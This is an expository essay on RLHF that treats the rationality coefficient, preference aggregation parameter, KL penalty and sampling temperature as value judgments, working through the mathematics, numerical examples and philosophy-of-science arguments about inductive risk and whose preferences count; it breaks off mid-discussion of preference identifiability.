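# Temperature and Regularization Settings as Value Judgments in AI Alignment

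## The four settings and where they act on a model

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. After its first training, on very large amounts of text, it can continue almost any passage but often answers plain questions badly. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), among other methods, to improve its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

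Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against that reward model. Developers now combine these steps with others, including further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

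Four hand-set numbers govern how comparisons turn into model behaviour. The rationality coefficient, η, is the assumed reliability of the people making the comparisons. The aggregation parameter, α, determines whose score counts when people disagree. The KL coefficient, λ, sets the penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. The sampling temperature, T, controls how randomly the finished model writes.

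### From comparisons to scores

The procedure starts from a reference model, which already answers questions tolerably, usually because developers have trained it on example answers. For a given prompt, it assigns each possible answer y a probability, π_ref(y). Developers draw two or more answers from it and ask an annotator to pick the best. Annotators often disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people choose among four answers at a time. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 60% of these choices, compared with 25% for random guessing.

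To get from choices to scores, developers need a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(η(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half and large positive numbers to values near 1. If an answer is one point better than its rival, people choose it 50% of the time with η = 0, 73% with η = 1, and 99.3% with η = 5. Papers on language models often leave η out, which amounts to setting η = 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is one example.

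A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns r. Training adjusts it until the choices that annotators really made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −ln σ(η(r(preferred) − r(rejected))). Given many votes on one pair, with a share p of them for A, a flexible enough model settles where its predicted probability equals p. Solving for the gap gives

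r(A) − r(B) = (1/η) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The votes therefore determine only the product of η and the gap. A developer who assumes that annotators are more consistent will infer a smaller gap in value from the same votes, and more votes cannot show that the assumption is wrong. The votes also don't determine the overall level of the scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices.

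The logistic curve is itself a choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that other rising curves with the same symmetry would also work, each with its own theory of the noise in people's choices. They add that using a single r assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noisy readings of one common truth.

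### One score from several people

Some researchers drop that assumption and fit a separate score function for each person. A model that is to serve all of them then needs a rule for combining the scores. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a log-average-exponential rule. For N people with scores r_1 to r_N,

r(y) = (1/α) · ln[(1/N) · Σ exp(α · r_i(y))].

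As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average of the N scores. A large positive α brings it close to the highest score, and a large negative α brings it close to the lowest, which is the score of the person the answer serves worst.

Suppose two people each give answer A 2 points and a third gives it −1, while all three give answer B half a point. B's combined score is 0.5 whatever α is. A's is 1 at α = 0, so A wins. With the same individual scores, A's combined score falls to about 0 at α = −1, so B wins.

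α does not appear in the standard procedure, because developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them. Fitting the model combines the preferences of different people.

### Training under a KL penalty

Training a language model only to maximize a reward model's scores tends to go badly. The reward model learned from answers of the kind the reference model writes, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. Lambert lists several results of optimizing for these scores too far, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong.

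The most common remedy, in use in most RLHF implementations as of 2026 according to Lambert, is a charge for moving away from the reference model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the movement:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π is the model in training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is 0 when the two models agree on every probability. It grows large when π puts real weight on answers that π_ref almost never gives. (People speak of a "KL distance", but swapping the two models changes the number, so it is no true distance.) RLHF then looks for the π that maximises

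[average of r(y) over the answers π gives] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

λ sets how many points of score the model loses per unit of divergence, so its size means little without the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where annotators judged only a text's style, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent and on topic, and they counted it as part of the definition of the task.

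The maximisation has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Divide the objective by λ and change its sign, so that the aim is now to minimise

Σ π(y) · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/λ].

Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers and serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms, ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/λ equals ln π*(y) + ln Z. Substituting this into the sum turns it into

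KL(π‖π*) − ln Z.

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*.

At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When λ is very large, the multiplier is close to 1 for every answer, so the model barely changes. As λ shrinks towards 0, almost all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer among those with nonzero probability under the reference model. Actual training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can list every possible answer.

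Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same target and does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives r(y) = λ · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ · ln Z. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula with η = 1, and the two Z terms cancel, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a classification loss for each pair,

−ln σ(λ · ln[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − λ · ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]),

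and developers minimise it directly over the language model. λ now sits inside the logistic function instead of in front of a penalty, but it is the same number and has the same effect on the optimum.

### Writing the answer

A finished model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score s for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

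probability of token i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ exp(s_j/T).

At T = 1, the model uses its trained probabilities unchanged. Raising T flattens them, and lowering it sharpens them until, near 0, the model picks the most likely token every time.

The Bradley-Terry model is a softmax over two answers with temperature 1/η, and π* is a softmax over all answers with temperature λ, weighted by the reference model. This is why so many different settings are called temperature.

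Dividing the raw scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Applied to whole answers from the trained model, it gives

π_T(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(λT)).

T therefore weakens or strengthens the influence of the scores, as λ does, and also flattens or sharpens the reference model, which λ does not change.

The formula is exact for whole answers, but real systems apply T token by token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that they differ. Both methods raise an answer's probability to the power 1/T, but whole-answer sampling then divides by the same constant for every answer, while token-by-token sampling rescales at every step and so divides by a product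 of constants that depend on the words already written. The two methods agree only if that product is the same for every answer.

Karan and Du illustrate the gap between whole-answer and token-by-token sampling with two-token answers. The answer ab has weight 0.40, while ba and bb have 0.25 each. Setting T = 0.5 squares the weights. Whole-answer sampling squares each answer's weight before adding, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a first token a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for a first token b, so 56% of answers start with a. Token-by-token sampling adds the weights for each first token before squaring, which gives 0.16 for a and 0.50² = 0.25 for b, so only 39% start with a.

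The gap between the methods depends on what can follow each token. For temperatures below 1, Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express it exactly using the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a measure of how spread out they are. In Karan and Du's example, b has two equally likely continuations and a has one, and the odds under the two methods differ by a factor of exactly two. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the methods coincide on the final token, where there are no continuations. For a one-token answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, the formula holds without qualification.

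Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that token-by-token temperature can change which of several longer answers is most likely, while whole-answer temperature never changes their order. They also show that developers can train for the whole-answer version by splitting the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights.

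The effect of T also depends on when it is applied. Before preference training, Ziegler and colleagues divided the starting model's raw scores by T, using 0.7 for the style tasks, and then trained and sampled at T = 1. This sharpens the reference model but leaves exp(r/λ) unchanged, so applying the same T after training would produce a different final model.

In one special case, λ and T have the same effect. Tomihari and Sato consider training in which an answer's score is the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The optimum is then π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/λ, the same distribution as whole-answer sampling from the reference model at T = λ/(1 + λ).

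### Symbols

The notation in this literature is easy to misread, mostly because β has several meanings. Many papers use it for the KL coefficient. In Rafailov and colleagues' paper, for example, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so a larger β pushes the model further away. Work on human choice often uses β for the rationality coefficient. The meaning of α varies almost as much.

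| Source | Symbol in the source | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | β | λ |
| Ziegler and colleagues | β | λ |
| Halpern and colleagues | β | 1/λ |
| Lambert, on regularization | λ_KL; β in some derivations | λ |
| Slocum and colleagues | β; α | λ; λT, with T acting on whole answers |
| Tomihari and Sato | β; α | λ; 1/T |
| Karan and Du | α | 1/T |

η, α, λ and T keep the meanings given at the start throughout. Only λ and T are temperatures in the strict sense, where a higher value means a flatter distribution. A higher η has the opposite effect and makes choices sharper.

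### Sixty per cent and ninety-eight per cent

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, that no other answers are possible, and that the reference model gives each half the time. Each answer is one token long, so the formula for T is exact. The votes go into a single pooled reward model, and the example leaves out α.

With η = 1, the fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The reference model assigns A and B equal probability, so after training the odds of A against B are exp(0.405/λ), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/λ.

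| η | λ | T | Odds of A to B | Share of outputs that are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 57.7 | 98.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 7.6 | 88.4% |

The divergence penalty explains the jump from the first row to the second. Moving from an even split to 98.3% raises the average score by about 0.20 points and adds 0.61 units of divergence. At λ = 1 the penalty for that divergence is 0.61 points, three times the gain. At λ = 0.1 it is only 0.06 points, so the move is worthwhile. A λ of 0.1 is within the typical range, which Slocum and colleagues put at 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, which also uses λ = 0.1, 80% of people prefer one answer and the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Researchers call this near-disappearance of the minority's answer "preference collapse" and have proved theorems about it.

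Other settings could also have produced the third row. When the reference model is evenly split, the odds of A are 1.5 raised to the power 1/(ηλT), so doubling any one of the three settings in the second row gives 88.4%. A developer may decide that annotators are more reliable, that the model should drift less, or that it should write more randomly. A user who saw only the outputs could not tell which of these the developer had decided.

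Doubling λ and doubling T have different effects when the reference model is uneven. If the reference model gives A only 20% of the time, the trained model gives A 93.5% of the time at λ = 0.1 and T = 1. Doubling λ lowers that to 65.5%, while doubling T lowers it to 79.2%. At λ = 1 and T = 1, the trained model gives A 27.3% of the time, so the match between votes and outputs in the first row depended on the reference model's even split as well as on λ.

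Whether 60% is a better figure than 98.3% depends on the kind of question. Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Slocum and colleagues consider the best way to reduce income inequality, and imagine a survey in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. They would prefer the model's answers to reflect that range of views. The same formula covers both questions, and nobody can tell from the vote counts which kind people were answering. The data alone determined the 60%, but not the 98.3%.

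## When a numerical setting counts as a value judgment

The choice between 60% and 98.3% resembles the one scientists face when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision involves an ethical judgment. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

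Scientists express this decision as a number when they choose the significance level of a statistical test. A scientist who tests at the 5% level accepts a false positive in one of every twenty tests where no effect exists. Rudner quotes a textbook of his day, which says that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels and that they became established without any strict theoretical justification.

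One objection is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability, which raises the same question again. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with some of the criticism of this answer but defends a stronger version of the argument. The objection is weaker for model settings because a developer cannot train a model without giving each setting a value. Leaving η out of the formula sets it to 1, and dropping the KL penalty sets λ to 0.

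### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that scientists take this risk long before they reach a conclusion. She uses research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms and more missed harms. False alarms lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while missed harms damage public health. Only a better experiment reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Douglas notes that scientists usually take the significance level from their field's tradition or from a statistical software package.

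Reading the data carries the same risk. Pathologists examined one set of rat liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven of them could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took majority votes. The new counts made dioxins look less dangerous, and the state of Maine relaxed its regulation. A pathologist has to lean one way or the other on a borderline slide. Calling every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers, and calling them all malignant will raise false alarms.

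Douglas allows values to help decide which errors to tolerate, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is still no reason to believe it. Since η represents how consistent annotators are, a developer may reasonably ask whether overestimating or underestimating that consistency is worse. Picking η = 5 because the resulting model is more pleasant would be the kind of mistake Douglas warns against. Choosing α means deciding directly whose score should count, so no choice of α can be factually wrong. Choosing λ involves both a factual question about how far the reward model stays accurate and a value judgment about how much variety to give up for a higher average score.

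Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies arguments of this kind to machine learning. She argues that values enter through the choices designers make within the algorithm itself, not only through the training data and how people use the results.

### Three tests

A numerical setting calls for a value judgment when all three of these hold:

1. The data do not determine the number.
2. Changing the number changes whom the model serves or which errors it makes.
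3. Someone could have chosen a different number.

These conditions exclude many cases. Douglas sees no need for ethical values where a scientist has virtually no chance of being wrong, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams. Similarly, η sometimes makes no difference. Rescaling the scores to a fixed variance before training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, cancels η, because changing it only scales all the scores together. Without rescaling, doubling η and halving λ changes the description of the annotators but not the answers. It therefore makes more sense to apply the tests to a whole configuration than to each number separately.

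The third condition also shows who is responsible. If the provider fixes T, the customer has made no judgment about it, though the provider may have.

### Mistakes, data points and votes

In the running example, 40% of annotators chose answer B. How a developer should treat those answers depends on why the developer asked for them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne uses the distinction to discuss how developers should choose, instruct and check annotators and combine their answers, but it also has fairly direct consequences for the numerical settings.

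If annotators extend the designers' judgment, a dissenting annotator has made a mistake. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. On this reading, η describes how reliably annotators reproduce the designers' choices, and developers can estimate it by labelling a sample themselves. They will want the model to give the answer they favour nearly always, and if that is B, they can overrule the 60% of annotators who disagree. But designers also disagree among themselves, as Ziegler and colleagues, whom Coyne also puts in this group, often did.

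If annotators are judging a matter of fact, a dissenting vote may be wrong but still counts as evidence. Suppose 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is then right about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. A 60–40 split in a large group can therefore be a good reason to give the majority answer almost always. The calculation fails when people share a misconception, because their errors are no longer independent, and we can't detect this from the votes alone.

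When the evidence is about a community's views, by contrast, the split is itself the finding, and a developer who treats the 40% as noise discards it. Coyne therefore considers a yes-or-no summary inappropriate and would keep the percentage. Some noise remains, because the sample may be unrepresentative and the same person may answer differently on another day. Asking people the same question twice would give some idea of how much each person's answers vary, which a developer can't learn from disagreement between different people.

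If annotators have authority, a dissenting annotation is a vote. A vote can't be incorrect, so reliability matters only in that the click should record what the annotator meant. The remaining question is how to combine the votes fairly. If 60% of annotators prefer A, majority rule would have the model always answer A, while a proportional rule would have it answer A 60% of the time. Coyne calls majority rule the default way of settling disagreements, and more defensible when people who lose on one issue can win on others, but says that the choice still needs a moral argument. On this reading, a developer who sets λ is choosing something close to an electoral system, and removing annotators because they disagree with the designers takes away their votes.

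Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's. Coyne suggests that instructions like this may partly explain why annotators agree so little. If so, a low estimate of η partly reflects unclear instructions, because two perfectly consistent people can disagree when they are answering different questions.

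Coyne recommends different procedures for different kinds of question. Designers could decide the model's tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge medication doses, a community sample could judge offensiveness, and a representative body could decide how the model handles political controversy. Using one η and one λ for every prompt would suit some of these questions but not others.

### The case for mere tuning

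An engineer could fairly object that training involves many hand-set numbers and nobody calls most of them moral choices. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) lists the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the stopping rule among choices that affect the final result. If affecting the result were enough to make a setting a value judgment, all of these would qualify and the term would be useless. Developers also have a technical reason to avoid setting λ too low, since people of every political view dislike a model that repeats itself.

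Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, makes the philosophical version of this objection, mainly against Johnson's argument. He accepts that data never single out one conclusion, but denies that choosing among conclusions therefore requires ethical or political values, because reasons concerned with accuracy can also guide the choice. A designer can build in existing knowledge of the subject. Some learning methods also come with a proof that, given enough data, they will probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in the set they search. And if nothing ultimately justifies going beyond the data, as Hume's problem of induction suggests, adding ethics does not supply the missing justification.

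This is a good argument against the claim that every design choice is moral, but it is less effective at showing that the four settings are free of value judgments. Sterkenburg separates stating a learning problem from solving it, and puts the choice of what to optimise in the first stage. λ and α are part of the objective, so they belong in that stage. His defence works best for η, which is an assumption about how people behave, but proofs about rationality and preference show that choices alone cannot supply the knowledge this assumption requires. He also concedes that value-laden judgments are inevitable in practice. However, several of his examples concern the amount of computation required or mathematical convenience, and a choice made for convenience need not favour anyone.

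Training is usually stable across a range of settings. Suppose 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, with an evenly split reference model and η = T = 1. The optimal model gives A 60% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 98% of the time at λ = 0.01. Both values lie within the typical range that Slocum and colleagues report. If training runs smoothly at both, stability is no reason to prefer either, and the choice determines how often the model gives the answer the 49% prefer. By the same reasoning, if two learning rates produce models that serve the same people equally well, choosing between them is only an engineering decision.

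The settings look more neutral than they are, partly because of their history. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the optimisation methods to control theory, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy in a physical system. An engineer can then tune a number until the system works. RLHF kept the methods but replaced that definition with a model of human preferences. The paper also quotes a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, which described its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" provided people supply enough feedback. More feedback makes the estimate of the 51% more precise, but it does not determine what λ should be.

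### Tuning against a metric

Developers can also train several versions with different values of λ, measure each one and keep the best, rather than picking the number by hand. The data then determine λ, so the setting does not meet the first test.

Tuning determines λ only once somebody has chosen the metric. In the 60–40 example, suppose the metric is the share of people who get the answer they prefer. A model that gives A 60% of the time scores 52%, one that gives A 98.3% of the time scores 59.7%, and one that always gives A scores 60%. Tuning will therefore move λ towards 0. If the metric is instead how closely the model's answers match the division of votes, tuning will set λ to 1, because the reference model in that example is evenly split. An engineer could competently follow either procedure without thinking about the 40% who prefer B.

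More rigorous methods have the same dependence. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes how to choose from a list of candidate settings with a guarantee that average loss stays within a target, except with some small probability. The user must supply the measure of loss, the target and the acceptable probability of failure. Choosing that probability raises the same question Rudner asked about significance levels.

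So the objection is correct that the judgment lies in the metric, and critics of a tuned λ should direct their arguments there. Shifting the judgment from λ to the metric can be an improvement, since people with no opinion about λ = 0.03 may well have one about whether a model should please as many users as possible. That benefit depends on the developer publishing the metric.

### Judgments that nobody made

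Suppose a developer copies λ = 0.1 from someone else's code without thinking about it, and minority answers disappear from the model as a result. It seems odd to say that the developer judged those answers unimportant.

In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four meanings of "value-laden". Values may justify a choice, motivate it, causally influence it, or be affected by it. The copied λ certainly affects something people care about, but nothing suggests that a view about minorities motivated it.

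Some philosophers hold that scientists can always avoid relying on values, because they could make any open choice at random. Others answer that deciding to flip a coin is itself a decision based on values. Ward finds that the answer depends on what it means for a choice to involve values. Flipping a coin can remove values from a person's motives for picking one option over another, but the consequences of that option are the same however the person chose it. It also removes the need to justify the choice by values, but only because the person has given up on justifying it. Similarly, copying a default may mean that the developer had no preference for the majority, but it provides no reason for the number.

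Rudner's argument survives this objection because it concerns what accepting a hypothesis requires. He said so explicitly, and added that only empirical study could show what individual scientists actually think. He objected to decisions made "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" because they leave part of the method out of control. Similarly, the three tests show that a setting needs a justification that refers to values, whether or not anyone had one in mind.

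A hidden judgment differs from an unintended effect, such as that of the copied λ, because somebody weighed the interests involved and did not say so. For example, a developer might lower λ because a model with firm opinions sells better, and describe the change as a performance improvement. Coyne worries about a related case, in which a company presents a model as the product of its annotators' judgments while its designers keep most of the control. Responsibility for harm then appears to shift to the annotators.

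Showing that a setting has an effect takes different evidence from showing that the developer intended it. An experiment that varies the regularization strength λ can show that minority answers disappear, but showing that anyone wanted this requires the developer's stated reasons, internal documents or testimony. Blame also differs between the two cases, since Douglas asks scientists to weigh only the consequences they can foresee. Once someone has measured the effect and told the developer, however, the developer can foresee it, and keeping λ at 0.1 is a decision to accept it.

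## Proofs about what people's choices reveal

A developer can't measure η, the consistency of people's choices, from votes alone, even though it looks more like a plain fact than the other three settings do. Votes determine only the product of η and the score gap, so someone who picks A 73% of the time may have η = 1 and value A one point more than B, or have η = 2 and value it half a point more.

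Economists use the same formula to study how people choose between goods or journeys, and call η the model's scale. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that setting the scale to 1 is just another way of saying that the data identify the product of the scale and the coefficients.

Researchers can estimate η itself only if they already know the scores. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use a calibration stage in which they give people a scoring rule, ask for feedback that follows it, and estimate η from how closely the feedback matches the rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is not feasible for most tasks. Researchers can't give annotators the correct scores for their own opinions. People may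 also be more consistent when applying a rule than when consulting their own views.

### A unit of measurement

For a single person, a wrong η is usually harmless. If a set of scores fits the person's choices at η = 1, the same scores divided by five fit equally well at η = 5. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the preference ordering. The ratios between the gaps in scores also stay the same.

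This holds only if the scores are free to shrink and grow. Some methods instead compare a list of candidate score functions whose sizes are set in advance. Suppose a developer considers only two possibilities, that A is one point better than B or that B is one point better than A, and starts with even odds. An annotator sees the pair ten times and picks A six times. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^η, and each vote for B divides them by e^η, so the odds end at e^(2η). From these same ten votes, the developer should be 69% sure that A is better if η = 0.4, 88% sure if η = 1, and 99.995% sure if η = 5.

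Ghosal and colleagues prove, more generally, that if a person picks an option d points worse than the best one, the true score function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−ηd). At η = 5 and d = 1 this is under 1%, so a single such slip is strong evidence against the true score function. They recommend guessing low when η is unknown, and they test experimentally how much a wrong guess worsens the results.

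### From assumed reliability to a model's answers

The unit also matters once developers combine the scores with a penalty measured in other units. At T = 1, and with a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of A against B are

(p/(1 − p))^(1/(ηλ)).

An uneven reference model multiplies this by its own odds and changes nothing else. Doubling the assumed η therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling λ, whatever the reference model. For a pair on which 60% of people prefer A, with an even reference model and λ = 0.1, the results are:

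| Assumed η | Inferred gap | Share of outputs that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 60% |

Perhaps surprisingly, a developer who trusts annotators more ends up with a model that follows the majority less strictly. If people are very reliable and still split 60–40, the two answers must be nearly equal in value, and so small a difference does not justify much drift from the reference model. If people are unreliable, even a 60–40 split suggests a large difference in value that noise has partly hidden.

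Halpern and colleagues treat the noise in people's comparisons and the strength of the penalty at separate stages, but direct preference optimization combines these stages. If η stays in the Bradley-Terry formula, η and λ appear in the loss only as their product, ηλ. Training with λ = 0.1 and η left out therefore produces the same model as training with η = 0.1 and λ = 1. The first description implies fairly reliable annotators and a weak penalty, while the second implies very noisy annotators and a strong penalty.

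Rescaling the scores to a fixed variance before training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, cancels η but also discards information about how lopsided the votes were. Suppose one group of annotators splits 55–45 on every prompt and another splits 90–10 in the same direction. The second group's score gaps are eleven times as large, but after rescaling, the two sets of scores are identical, and the same λ produces the same model from both. Whoever sets λ must then decide how far a narrow majority should prevail without that information in the scores.

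### Comparing one person with another

Suppose Ruth picks A over B 95% of the time, and Daniel picks B over A 60% of the time. With η = 1 for both, Ruth's gap is 2.94 points in favour of A and Daniel's is 0.41 points in favour of B, so A has the higher average score. But Daniel may be less consistent than Ruth. If his η is 0.1, the same choices imply a gap of 4.05 points in favour of B, and B has the higher average. The result reverses whenever Daniel's η is below about 0.14, and we cannot tell from his choices whether it is.

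Each person's own ranking is the same in both versions, but the weight of Daniel's preference relative to Ruth's changes. Economists call weighing one person's preferences against another's an interpersonal comparison of utility. They have long disagreed about whether utility measures welfare in a way that allows such comparisons or only represents each person's ranking. Using one η for everyone makes the comparison by assuming that whoever chooses more consistently cares more.

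Developers who pool all the choices make the same comparison without computing a score for each person. If Ruth and Daniel make equal numbers of choices, A gets 67.5% of the votes, because her consistent choices shift the total more than his hesitant ones do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the formula as a social-choice assumption once annotators differ. It adds that direct preference optimization has the same problem, since removing the separate reward model does not supply a theory of whose preferences count. Proofs about combining preferences address the welfare loss this can cause across a population.

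How consistently someone chooses an answer may show how strongly they prefer it. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model links larger differences in utility to choice probabilities nearer 0 or 1, so ordinary comparisons carry information about how strongly people feel. This is plausible for one person across several questions, since people rarely hesitate over a large difference. It is much less plausible when comparing different people. Daniel might choose inconsistently because he is tired, found the instructions confusing, or sees merit in both answers while caring a great deal about the subject.

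Economists working in discrete-choice econometrics have dealt with this problem for decades. They fit these formulas to estimate how much each feature of a product, such as its price, matters to a group of shoppers. If every estimate for one group is half that for another, the first group may care half as much about everything or may choose half as consistently. Researchers cannot estimate both differences from the choices alone. In 1993 Swait and Louviere showed how to estimate the ratio between two groups' scales by assuming that the groups have the same tastes. A researcher who assumes equal scales can instead estimate the difference in tastes.

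More elaborate models still have to assume one or the other. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets both tastes and scale vary from person to person, and compares this approach with simpler ones on ten data sets. It builds on the suggestion that much of the apparent variety in tastes is actually variety in how randomly people choose. Hess and Rose reply that such models fit better, when they do, because they allow more flexible patterns of taste. All of a person's estimates rise and fall together if only scale varies, but the same happens if people who care about speed also care about comfort. Hess and Rose accept that studies might separate scale from tastes using outside evidence, such as measured characteristics of the respondents or a second set of questions.

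Developers often have less information, because they may not separate one annotator's choices from another's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so comparisons between pairs are not enough. Numerical ratings do not solve the problem either. According to *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models to individual raters, some annotators spread their ratings widely across a scale from 0 to 100 and others keep them in a narrow range, and pooling the ratings mixes these habits with real differences in quality.

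A developer could rescale each person's scores so that everyone's cover the same range. In the example, this gives Ruth and Daniel one vote each, and A and B tie. Many people would find that fairer, but rescaling is still an interpersonal comparison, since it assumes that the choice matters equally to both.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

People can also teach a machine by showing it what to do or by correcting it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe these kinds of feedback with one formula. A person who demonstrates a route for a robot has implicitly chosen it from all possible routes. A person who pushes the robot's arm has chosen that push from all possible pushes, and a person who switches the robot off has chosen that over doing nothing. The formula makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(η · r), where r is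 the score of the robot behaviour that the choice stands for.

To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, and each piece can have its own η. The ratios between these values determine which kind of feedback prevails. Suppose again that a robot must either cross a rug or go around it, and that one route is a point better than the other. A person demonstrates crossing the rug, then twice picks the route around it when asked to compare the two. The demonstration adds η_demonstration to the log-odds that crossing is better, and the comparisons subtract 2 · η_comparison. The robot should therefore go around the rug if the two values are equal, but cross it if the designer assumes that demonstrations are three times as reliable as comparisons.

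We can learn more from the data here than we can when comparing Ruth and Daniel. When the same person gives both demonstrations and comparisons, the unknown scale of the scores cancels, so the ratio of the two η values can be measured. This assumes that people demonstrate and compare according to the same values, so that the same scores lie behind both. Ghosal and colleagues found that researchers usually left η out or used the same η for every kind of feedback, even though driving a robot along a good route can be much harder than recognising one.

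### Preferences and irrationality

So far, η has been the only unknown in how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much anyone could learn without assuming any formula for this. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help.

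Consider an annotator who always picks the longer of two answers. Three explanations fit perfectly:

- The annotator is rational and wants long answers.
- The annotator is anti-rational, wants short answers, and always picks what they want least.
- The annotator is indifferent, wants nothing, and picks long answers regardless.

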